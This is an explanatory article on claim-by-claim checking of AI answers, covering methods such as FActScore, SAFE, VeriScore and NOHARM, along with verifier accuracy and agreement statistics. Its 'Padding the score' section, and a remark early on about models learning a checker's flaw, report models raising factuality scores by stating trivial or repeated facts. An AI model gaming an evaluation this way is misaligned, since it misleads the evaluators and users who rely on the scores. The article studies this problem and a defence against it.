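# Checking expert-level AI answers claim by claim

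## Why a specialist's verdict is split into smaller checks

Claim-by-claim checking is a way to evaluate the long answers that AI systems write to specialist questions. An evaluator breaks an answer into claims, which are true-or-false statements that someone can check one at a time. Researchers call this step decomposition. A person or a program checks each claim, and a rule combines the results into a score or a decision. The older alternative is holistic judgment, in which a specialist such as a doctor, lawyer, engineer or mathematician reads the entire answer and gives one verdict. The systems under test are mostly large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Evaluators use claim-by-claim checking to compare these systems, and developers use it to choose or correct the text on which they train new ones.

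### What a single verdict hides

A primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can write to a specialist, who reads the record and sends back a plan with tests to order, drugs to start and advice for the patient. Many doctors now put such questions to an AI system. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a medical safety test built from 100 consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Its simplified example is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good plan includes a urinalysis, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back; opioids, an advanced scan or a trip to the emergency room would do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system's plan includes the urinalysis and the right antibiotic but omits the advice and adds a scan. Specialists might disagree on whether to pass it, and a developer couldn't learn what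 to fix from a pass or fail alone.

Wu and colleagues asked specialists to rate actions instead of plans. They drew up 4,249 possible actions for the 100 cases, and three physicians rated each on a nine-point scale, where a high score means that leaving the action out could harm the patient and a low score means that taking it could. With these ratings they could count errors by type. Depending on the AI system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A reader easily misses an omission in a plan that is otherwise sound. (Some of these omissions are probably a matter of wording, since the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it.)

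A verdict also does not show how much the reviewer noticed. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. In the first paper, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine on average. They noticed a biased randomization most often. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. So an editor who sees only a favourable verdict cannot tell whether the work is good or the reviewer missed its errors. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients seem to do no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

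Two specialists who both read everything may still disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test for language models. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Differences between strict and lenient graders explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Real uncertainty in medicine seems not to matter either, since physicians split on 13.4% of the cases with such uncertainty and 13.2% of those without. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but this accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained. These physicians were already judging single criteria, so splitting an answer into smaller checks does not eliminate disagreement.

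Splitting a verdict into smaller checks may narrow the disagreement between graders. Whole-answer grading leaves graders to decide how much each flaw should count. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes some graders who accepted any answer containing the expected information, even if the extra text had errors. Some penalised invented medical terms, while others let them pass. A verdict on each part removes some of that freedom. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers: a rating for the whole summary, and an average of yes-or-no verdicts on each clause. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between annotators fell from 14.0 points to 7.8, and on the stories from 18.5 to 6.8. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because averaging many small verdicts smooths out individual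 quirks. But both methods put the summarizers in the same order, and annotators who judged only half the clauses came close to the full ranking of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.89).

### Too few people who can judge the whole

The other reason for splitting a verdict is the specialist labour that grading requires. In a growing number of fields, AI systems write answers as good as a specialist's, and it takes a specialist to grade them. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, whose plans scored below those of the leading AI systems even when the physicians had an AI assistant. Generalists would probably be unreliable judges of such plans, and specialists have limited time for grading because they also treat patients. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks (the 100 cases plus 1,000 variants with altered details), so testing 24 systems once produces 26,400 plans, while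 the panel had only 29 physicians.

Because the panel rated individual actions, it only had to do its work once. A language model extracts the actions from each new plan and matches them to the rated list, and a scoring rule turns the matched ratings into a score. Training requires even more verdicts, and the same approach can supply them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses one splitting-and-checking procedure both to build its training data and to test the resulting models. This is risky because the model can learn a flaw in the checker, and a test that uses the same checker can then miss it.

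### The common steps

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the sequence that most such procedures follow. One sentence such a procedure might check is "Nitrofurantoin is a first-line drug for uncomplicated bladder infections, but avoid it in severe kidney disease."

A splitter, usually a language model, cuts the sentence into two claims, one about when to use the drug and one about when to avoid it. Each is an atomic claim, meaning that it states one fact and that cutting it further would produce nothing useful to check. The second claim contains "it", so the splitter rewrites the claim as "Doctors should avoid nitrofurantoin in patients with severe kidney disease", a step called decontextualization. A search program then looks for evidence in Wikipedia, on the web or in a fixed set of documents. A verifier,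 which can be a person, a model or a program, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or not supported. In one of its tests, *Stick to What You Know* adds a third label, "not known", for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Finally, a rule combines the labels.

The way an answer is split can affect the result of the check. Magomere and colleagues want each claim to be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense alone and have the level of detail that the verifier handles best. They also want the claims together to cover everything checkable in the sentence. Across the same six test settings, the average number of claims per text ranged from 1.66 with one splitter to 22.92 with another. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that different counts produce different scores for the same text, and that a splitter can also change whether a claim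 is true. If an answer contains a wrong birth date and the splitter writes down the right one, the error is lost before anyone checks it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore requires its splitter to preserve negations, quantities, times and qualifiers, such as "severe" in the caution about kidney disease, which would be overstated without it.

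Current tools vary the steps mainly to save money or avoid pointless checks. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE runs web searches for every fact, VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and FaStFact skips searches where a model is already confident of the verdict. Tools also combine the results differently. Many evaluators take a plain average, NOHARM weights errors by the severity of the harm, and *Retromorphic Testing* flags the entire answer if any claim lacks support.

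### Sources, code and proofs

The evidence a verifier can use depends on the field. In medicine, law or history, it compares a claim with a source, so its verdict is only as reliable as that source. The source may be a guideline, a court decision, an encyclopedia article or, in NOHARM, a list that specialists rated beforehand.

A verifier can check software by running the code, typically on a test suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct results. Passing the suite shows only how the program behaves on those inputs.

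Mathematics allows stronger checks. A computer can use formal rules to check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. That leaves very little room for a mistake in the reasoning, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Measuring the answer and the verifier

The usual score is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave the measure its standard form and attached three conditions to it: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The paper tested biographies against Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Treatment plans fail at least the second condition, which is why NOHARM needs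 its severity weights.

Factual precision ignores whatever an answer leaves out, so an answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. Coverage measures how much of what a good answer should contain is actually there, and in NOHARM nearly every system did worse on it than on precision. Coverage is also harder to automate. A specialist has to decide what a good answer should contain, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes were markedly worse at noticing missing information than wrong information. Five kinds of remedy, from rewording the instructions to taking more votes, failed to bring the detection of missing information up to a usable level.

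A verifier can err by passing a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false rejection). Counting either kind of error requires a reference label, which is the verdict the evaluator treats as correct. This label usually comes from a specialist.

Since specialists disagree, evaluators also want to know how much agreement to expect between two judges. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who handed out labels at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

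κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so the observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.69.

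The correction matters most when one label is rare, as false claims often are. Imagine a verifier that accepts everything. On an answer with 10% false claims it agrees with the specialist 90% of the time, and its kappa is 0. Real figures show the gap too: in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked AI answers right or wrong, and pairs of them agreed on 84.1% of answers on average with a kappa of only 0.61. NOHARM's automatic grader reached 0.80 against physicians, who reached 0.78 among themselves. (That version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

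### An answer with thirty claims

Suppose that an answer contains 30 claims and that 3 of them are false. Its true factual precision is 27/30, or 0.90. The verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average the result looks like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 25.65 | 1.35 | 27 |
| False claims | 0.60 | 2.40 | 3 |
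| All claims | 26.25 | 3.75 | 30 |

The measured score is 26.25/30, or 0.875, which is close to the true share of 0.90 partly because the two kinds of error offset each other. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies each group's share by the rate at which the verifier accepts it and adds the results: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.875. An evaluator who knows the error rates can work backwards to recover the true share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends: (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90. The error rates have to come from a sample with reference labels, and they may not hold elsewhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to 65,704 pairs using rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the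 paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the rates carry over to such pairs.

The average isn't much help to someone who has to act on this answer. The chance that the verifier catches all three false claims is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so it has about a 49% chance of missing at least one. More than a third of the claims it flags are true, so whoever follows up wastes time on them.

A rule that rejects an answer after a single flag would almost always stop this one, but it would also reject most good answers. A flawless answer with 30 claims would pass only 21% of the time, because the verifier has 30 chances to raise a false alarm.

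These probabilities assume that the verifier's errors are independent, but they probably aren't. Three false claims may stem from one misunderstanding, or the verifier may rely on the same faulty source for all of them. The chance of missing at least one drops to 20% if the verifier always catches or misses all three together, and rises to 60% if its misses never coincide. The expected score is 0.875 in both cases, so a good average can't be used to tell them apart.

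### Two assumptions

Scoring text by its parts predates today's language models. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau split summaries into content units no longer than a clause and weighted each unit by the number of human-written summaries that contained it. They treated the units as independent and acknowledged that this ignores the units' order and how they depend on one another.

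Claim-by-claim checking starts from the same simplifying assumption, that a verifier can judge each part separately. This does not always hold in medicine, where two drugs that are each reasonable may be dangerous together. NOHARM therefore let its specialists mark actions as alternatives, as dependent on one another or as incompatible, though Wu and colleagues admit that their rules for linked actions are simpler than real care.

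The second assumption is that the quality of the whole follows from the quality of the parts. The matching rankings that Krishna and colleagues found support this, at least for summaries and on average, but it can fail for a single answer. A treatment plan with 29 sound statements and one lethal dose has a factual precision of 0.97, and an argument with one false step in thirty may not prove its conclusion.

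## Biographies checked fact by fact

In early 2023, Min and colleagues built FActScore, the first widely used claim-by-claim score for chatbot text. They tested it on biographies, which consist mostly of dates, jobs, places and works that a verifier can look up one at a time.

### FActScore

Min and colleagues chose 183 people of varied nationality and fame from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They asked for a biography of each person from ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT, and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. InstructGPT then split each sentence into atomic claims, which the researchers call atomic facts, and freelancers corrected the splits. A second group of freelancers, with experience in fact-checking, looked up each fact in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The average biography had between 26 and 41 facts, depending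 on the system, and cost about $4 to check. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so labelling whole sentences would have been quicker but less accurate.

The score of an answer is its factual precision, and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote. The average excludes refusals, so declining doesn't lower a system's score, and ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. One biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed a television show that Wikipedia did not connect with her. The splitter also extracted the fact that the show is a TV show, which the annotators marked irrelevant, so one mistake lowered the score twice.

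InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three did worse on little-known people and towards the end of a text. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, and about 70% of their disagreements were over debatable facts. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but its text shows that someone else had invented the metal detector about fifty years before his patent, so it is unclear whether the article supports the claim that he was an inventor.

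Min and colleagues then automated the checking. A search program fetches passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to judge whether each fact is true. One version used ChatGPT as the verifier. Another used a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, and accepted a fact only if a second program also accepted it. That program hides each word of the fact and estimates how likely the word is, given the source. The table compares the two versions' scores with the human ones. F1 measures how well a verifier finds unsupported facts. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged facts that are unsupported and the share of unsupported facts that the verifier flags.

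| Author of the biographies | Human score | Llama's score | ChatGPT's score | Llama's F1 | ChatGPT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 65.8 |

The paper's headline error of below 2% is the gap between two averages, and no single verifier achieves it for all three systems. Llama's gap was at most 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 for PerplexityAI. As a verifier, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than Llama for all three systems, but its average was less accurate for two of them. Most of its mistakes were false acceptances, while Llama's false acceptances and false rejections roughly cancelled out. Both verifiers put the three systems in the right order, so FActScore was accurate enough in 2023 for ranking systems, but not for identifying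 which sentences a reader should distrust.

### SAFE and the length of an answer

A fact missing from Wikipedia isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Wikipedia with Google. Its program, SAFE, splits an answer into facts, rewrites each to make sense alone, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, a language model writes a search query, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and decides whether the results support the fact.

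"Long-form factuality in large language models" tested SAFE on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies and found that it agreed with the human annotators on 72%. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. This is weaker evidence that SAFE outperforms people than it seems, because the annotators had used only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. Some of the apparent human errors were therefore probably gaps in Wikipedia. And if SAFE was wrong in 24% of all the disagreements, it was wrong on at least 7% of all the facts. But it cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

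Wei and colleagues also wanted a score that an answer of one safe sentence couldn't win. Suppose that an answer contains N claims, that the evidence supports S of them, and that the evaluator expects a full answer to have K supported claims. Then

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

with a score of 0 if S is 0. P is factual precision, and R rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches 1.

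Suppose a short answer has 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and a long answer has 60 claims, 36 of them supported. With K = 32, the short answer has P = 0.80 and R = 0.50, so its F1@K is 0.80/1.30, or 0.62. The long answer has P = 0.60 and R = 1, so its F1@K is 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. The long answer scores higher even though it has 24 unsupported claims and the short one has 4. With K = 16, the short answer also has R = 1 and its score rises to 0.89, while the long answer's score stays at 0.75.

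The choice of K therefore determines how much length affects the score, and evaluators usually base it on the answers they are comparing. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims extracted per answer across all systems in a field, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the same metric with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, adding a few systems that write long answers can lower the scores of the others. In *VERISCORE*, length also affected the results on questions that need only short answers, where K was 4. GPT-4o had higher precision than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower score, because it averaged 3.4 claims per answer and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 5.5.

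R also measures coverage poorly, because any K supported claims give a full score, even if they leave out what the reader needed to know.

### One sentence, split badly

FActScore and F1@K both start from a list of claims, and a bad list can lower the score of an accurate sentence. Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented astronomer, Ana Reis: "In 1962 she became one of the first women to direct an observatory in Portugal, and her brilliant leadership lasted until 1970." A careful splitter would extract three claims, each containing her name. The first is that she became director of an observatory in Portugal in 1962, the second that she was one of the first women to direct one there, and the third that she stopped in 1970. If the source supports all three, the sentence scores 100%.

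A careless splitter might produce this:

| Extracted claim | Fault | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She became director of an observatory in 1962. | Nothing shows who "she" is | Not supported |
| Ana Reis was the first woman to direct an observatory in Portugal. | Without "one of", a true statement becomes false | Not supported |
| Ana Reis's leadership was brilliant. | This is an opinion | Not supported |
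| Ana Reis directed an observatory in Portugal. | None by itself | Supported |
| Ana Reis directed an observatory in Portugal until 1970. | It repeats the claim above | Supported |

The score is now 2/5, or 40%, for a sentence without an error in it.

Real splitters make these mistakes. FActScore's produced "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the person. The missing name did little harm in the original experiment because the program searched only that person's Wikipedia page, but a Google search for the same words could return anyone's films. The original scores also included opinions. Min and colleagues sampled 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective. In a typical case, the chatbot had copied a journalist's praise from Wikipedia.

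Song and colleagues give an example of double counting by SAFE. From one statement about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the praise is unfounded, the statement still gets two points out of four.

Their own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity a reader needs to pick it out. The splitter receives up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it, so it can replace pronouns with names. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories. Three annotators compared its lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in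 334 of 360 judgments. They were instructed to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. The result therefore shows that the splitter works as designed, but it doesn't show that the final scores are more accurate.

In five texts, SAFE's filter for irrelevant facts removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the claims it removed were relevant.

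### Adding context to a claim

Adding detail to a claim can resolve an unclear pronoun, but it also puts back facts that the split was meant to separate. "Ana Reis, an astronomer born in Porto in 1921, became director of an observatory in 1962" makes clear who she is, but adds three facts to the claim about her directorship. If the birth year is wrong, a verifier may reject the claim even if the part about the directorship is correct. If the splitter adds the same description to every claim about her, that one error can lead the verifier to reject them all.

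*DnDScore* (2024) examines this conflict in biographies and finds that claims with added context are less atomic and overlap more, because they take in information from neighbouring claims. It proposes giving the verifier both the short claim and the context, but asking it to judge only the short claim. The context then helps the verifier identify the person without being checked itself.

Claim size affects the score even when the checking contains no mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same biographies by claim and by sentence. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. For GPT-4o, it was 79% and 53%. A sentence with five claims fails if one of them is false, while the other four still count in a score by claim. Part of the gap also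 arises because Bouchard and colleagues left opinions out of the claim count but not out of the sentence count. A factual precision of 72% therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know how finely the splitter divided the text.

### Padding the score

If a true claim always adds to the score, a system can raise its score by saying obvious things. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that just says ten times that he is a human would have perfect factual precision. Mistral, an open language model, had a FActScore of 54.0% on ordinary biographies. Its score rose to 83.0% when they trained it to state trivial facts, and to 78.0% when they trained it to repeat itself. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after being trained to state trivial facts. Switching to SAFE or to a finer splitter didn't help.

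Core, their remedy, is a filter between the splitter and the verifier. It gives each claim a weight for how informative it is, and then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. To calculate the weights, Jiang and colleagues first list statements h that are true of almost anyone in the field, such as "this is a person" or "this person exists". A language model estimates how probable the claim c is, given each of these statements, and the weight is

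w(c) = the smallest value, over all h, of −log p(c | h)

If "Ana Reis breathes" has a probability of 0.99 given that she is a person, its weight is about 0.01. If "Ana Reis directed an observatory in 1962" has a probability of 0.001, its weight is about 6.9. In practice, Core also drops any claim already implied by the list of obvious statements. Of the four claims about Longwood House, it would keep only the longest, since that one implies the other three and is the least predictable, and the statement would then be either right or wrong.

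With Core's filtering, scores for ordinary Mistral biographies fell slightly, from 54.0% to 49.6%, while scores for the trivial ones fell to 36.2% and for the repetitive ones to 21.9%. Scores for GPT-2's trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did after filtering.

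The filter has a drawback in other fields. On medical questions, it lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3% by excluding claims that were too predictable. It is hard to tell how many of these were padding and how many were sound basic advice, which a doctor may need to give even when it is obvious.

Padding seems to be a small problem in text that nobody has tuned to score well. When *DnDScore* applied Core to ordinary biographies, FActScore changed by less than two points for all but one method of splitting the text into claims, and fell by almost four points for that one. Padding matters much more when a developer trains a model to raise the score, because the model can learn to pad even if nobody intends it.

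### When a split helps the verifier

The work described so far evaluates the quality of the claims. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting a text makes the final verdict more accurate. They gave verifiers the same texts whole and in pieces, then combined the results for the pieces into one verdict on each text. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

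Splitting statements from Wikipedia into smaller claims with FActScore's method raised the score of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to check, but each one adds another chance of a bad search or a garbled claim. A verifier that already checks whole statements well gains too little from the easier claims to make up for the added errors.

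Results vary with the splitter. On longer ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, FActScore's splitter lowered balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, while VeriScore's raised it to 67.3%. FActScore's splitter tends to cut simple statements into redundant or vague pieces, and VeriScore's more often leaves out context. When a model reviewed FActScore's pieces for such faults and rewrote them, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, which suggests that much of the loss came from flaws in the pieces rather than from splitting itself.

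Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, fit the size of claims to the verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. Despite the name, a higher atomicity means a coarser claim. Each verifier does best at a certain size, probably because of the texts it was trained on. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a splitter, rewarding it for making the verifier more confident. This raised verification accuracy by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

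A verifier's confidence may still favor claims that are too coarse. In the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, the method of Lu and colleagues averaged fewer than two claims per text and reached a verification F1 of 65.9, while FActScore's splitter produced about 23 claims and reached 65.5. Two splitters produced about 8 claims each. VeriScore's reached 69.8, and one that Magomere and colleagues trained for both claim quality and verifier accuracy reached 71.8. The methods did not all use the same models, so the exact gaps don't mean much, but both extremes scored lower than the two methods in between.

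Part of the reason is that, in the tests on single sentences and short passages, a text counted as supported only if every claim in it passed. Each extra claim therefore gave the verifier another chance to wrongly fail a text whose claims were all supported. Averaging the verdicts, as FActScore does, avoids this problem. How finely to split a text into claims thus also depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts.

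### Cost and missing evidence

Long lists of claims are also slow to check. SAFE's extra rewriting and filtering took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 and no parallel processing. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 GPT-4o answers with the first version of VeriScore and then trained smaller open models to do the work.

*FaStFact* (2025) saves money by extracting claims from larger chunks of text instead of sentence by sentence. It also has a model judge each claim before any search, and searches the web only for claims on which the model's confidence is low. This second step relies on the model's confidence, which is least reliable for facts that few documents mention. For the claims it searches, FaStFact uses whole web pages, while SAFE and VeriScore use only the short snippets on the results page.

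Evidence is often missing. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google's snippets, and 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were impossible to decide. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that an answer is false or only that the snippets lacked the evidence to judge it. Reading whole pages may not help much. Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 of the undecided claims, which settled one. Two others were too vague to check, and further searching on the remaining twelve found only a weak contradiction of one. The sample is small, but it suggests that some claims need an expert's reasoning more than they need a longer document.

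### How reliable splitting is now

Splitters have improved a great deal since InstructGPT. In 2023, the freelancers who corrected the facts it extracted split 18% of them further and merged 34%. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their splitter, and two of them checked 410 extracted claims by hand. The claims came from 15 answers, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the splitter missed three claims.

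One unfaithful claim in 410 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, and the limit is somewhat higher if we account for claims from the same answer not being independent. That is far below the error rates of the verifiers. A current model now seems to split encyclopedic text about a named person or thing reliably enough that an evaluator should worry about the verifier first. Splitting also made the verdicts more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.84 on claims, but only 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences.

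The audit covers two of the four faults in the sentence about Ana Reis, the unresolved pronoun and the lost qualifier. It did not count claims that repeat one another or claims that are too fine or too coarse, and Bouchard and colleagues removed opinions in a separate step. The topics were also easy. Each answer described one well-defined subject, and outside the biographies Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. Explanations and arguments are harder to split into claims. Song and colleagues found that claims from answers to everyday "explain this to me" questions averaged 12 words, against 7 in biographies. In one of their examples, a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A verifier can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one led to the other.

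Specialist arguments seem even harder to split into claims. *Peerify* (2026) tests three splitters on reviews of scientific papers, where writers constantly refer to "the method" or "Figure 1". An AI judge rated only 31% to 45% of the extracted claims as atomic and 33% to 52% as self-contained. At least one of the splitters was a small model, and nobody has run the same audit on Gemini's claims from such reviews, so the gap between reviews and biographies overstates the effect of the subject matter. But a medical plan or a legal opinion resembles a peer review more than a short biography, so an evaluator in those fields should check a sample of the extracted claims by hand before trusting any score based on them.

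## How accurate automatic verifiers are on medicine and rare facts

Biographies are an easy test for a verifier because an encyclopedia states most of the relevant facts outright, whereas medical sources often don't. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer recommends that adults take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the retrieved passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. The verifier has to convert one into the other and decide whether the passage applies to adults.

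### Chatbot answers and the medical literature

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions with long answers. Clinicians in mental health and prenatal care had highlighted the false parts of each answer and explained what was wrong. The researchers split the answers into 27,751 claims. For each claim, a search program fetched ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from research papers, textbooks and a clinical reference work. A language model then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or, if the passages conflicted, "ambiguous". To compare these labels with the clinicians' marks, the researchers counted a sentence as flagged if the verifier refuted any claim in it.

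With the best search program, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 17.0% of the sentences that the clinicians had marked. Some of the marks were doubtful, so five clinicians reviewed all 225 marked sentences, which contain 677 claims, and kept 86 as factual errors. GPT-5.4 found 22 of these 86 errors (25.6%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 139 sentences. Its verdicts were correct for 64% of the sentences, but accepting every sentence would have been correct for 62%, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.15. This subset is unusually hard, since a clinician had already objected to every sentence in it. However, the five clinicians saw the verifiers' votes while they reviewed, which may have biased their labels towards those votes.

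Changing parts of the system rarely helped:

| System | Share of the 86 errors found |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a search program trained on medical text | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with Google instead of the medical collection | 17.4% |
| MedGemma, a model trained for medicine | 16.3% |
| Mistral Small 3, a small general model from early 2025 | 34.9% |

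The 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 25.6% runs from 17.5% to 35.7%, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral Small 3's lead mostly to lucky guesses, because more than a third of its explanations contained a faulty step. But its flags were right about as often as GPT-5.4's (55% against 56%), so it may lead because it flags more often.

### Failures to find evidence and failures to read it

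A verifier can miss an error because the search returned the wrong passages or because the verifier misread the right ones. To tell these causes apart, Huang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, grade 200 passages from each search program and 281 explanations from each verifier. The table shows the results for the best search program and for GPT-5.4.

| Stage | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
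| Finding | The passage concerns a different or merely related drug or condition | 43.5% |
| Finding | It does not match the claim's patients or circumstances | 73.0% |
| Finding | It comes from a weak source, such as a small study or an opinion | 46.5% |
| Finding | It takes no position on the claim | 58.0% |
| Finding | It is a fragment without enough context | 4.5% |
| Reading | The verifier overlooks relevant passages or relies on the wrong ones | 3.6% |
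| Reading | It misunderstands a passage | 1.4% |
| Reading | It draws a conclusion that the passages don't justify | 8.2% |
| Reading | It is too confident or too hesitant | 5.3% |
| Reading | Its label contradicts its own explanation | 0.4% |

Only 14.5% of the passages passed every check, compared with 89% of the explanations. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to use evidence well but get poor evidence from the search. Weaker verifiers use evidence less well. With the same search program, Mistral Small 3 ignored relevant passages in 20.6% of cases and misunderstood them in 16%. Claude's grades for the explanations are less certain than its grades for the passages, because they agreed less with human annotators' grades (a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.86).

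Poor evidence can also lead a verifier to mark a wrong claim as supported. GPT-5.4 marked every claim as supported in 38 of the 86 sentences with errors. One answer in MedExpert equated dizziness on standing up with orthostatic hypotension, and a clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 marked the claim as refuted when given textbook passages, which define the condition as a drop in blood pressure. When given Google results, it marked the claim as supported, partly because a hospital's website used the two terms interchangeably.

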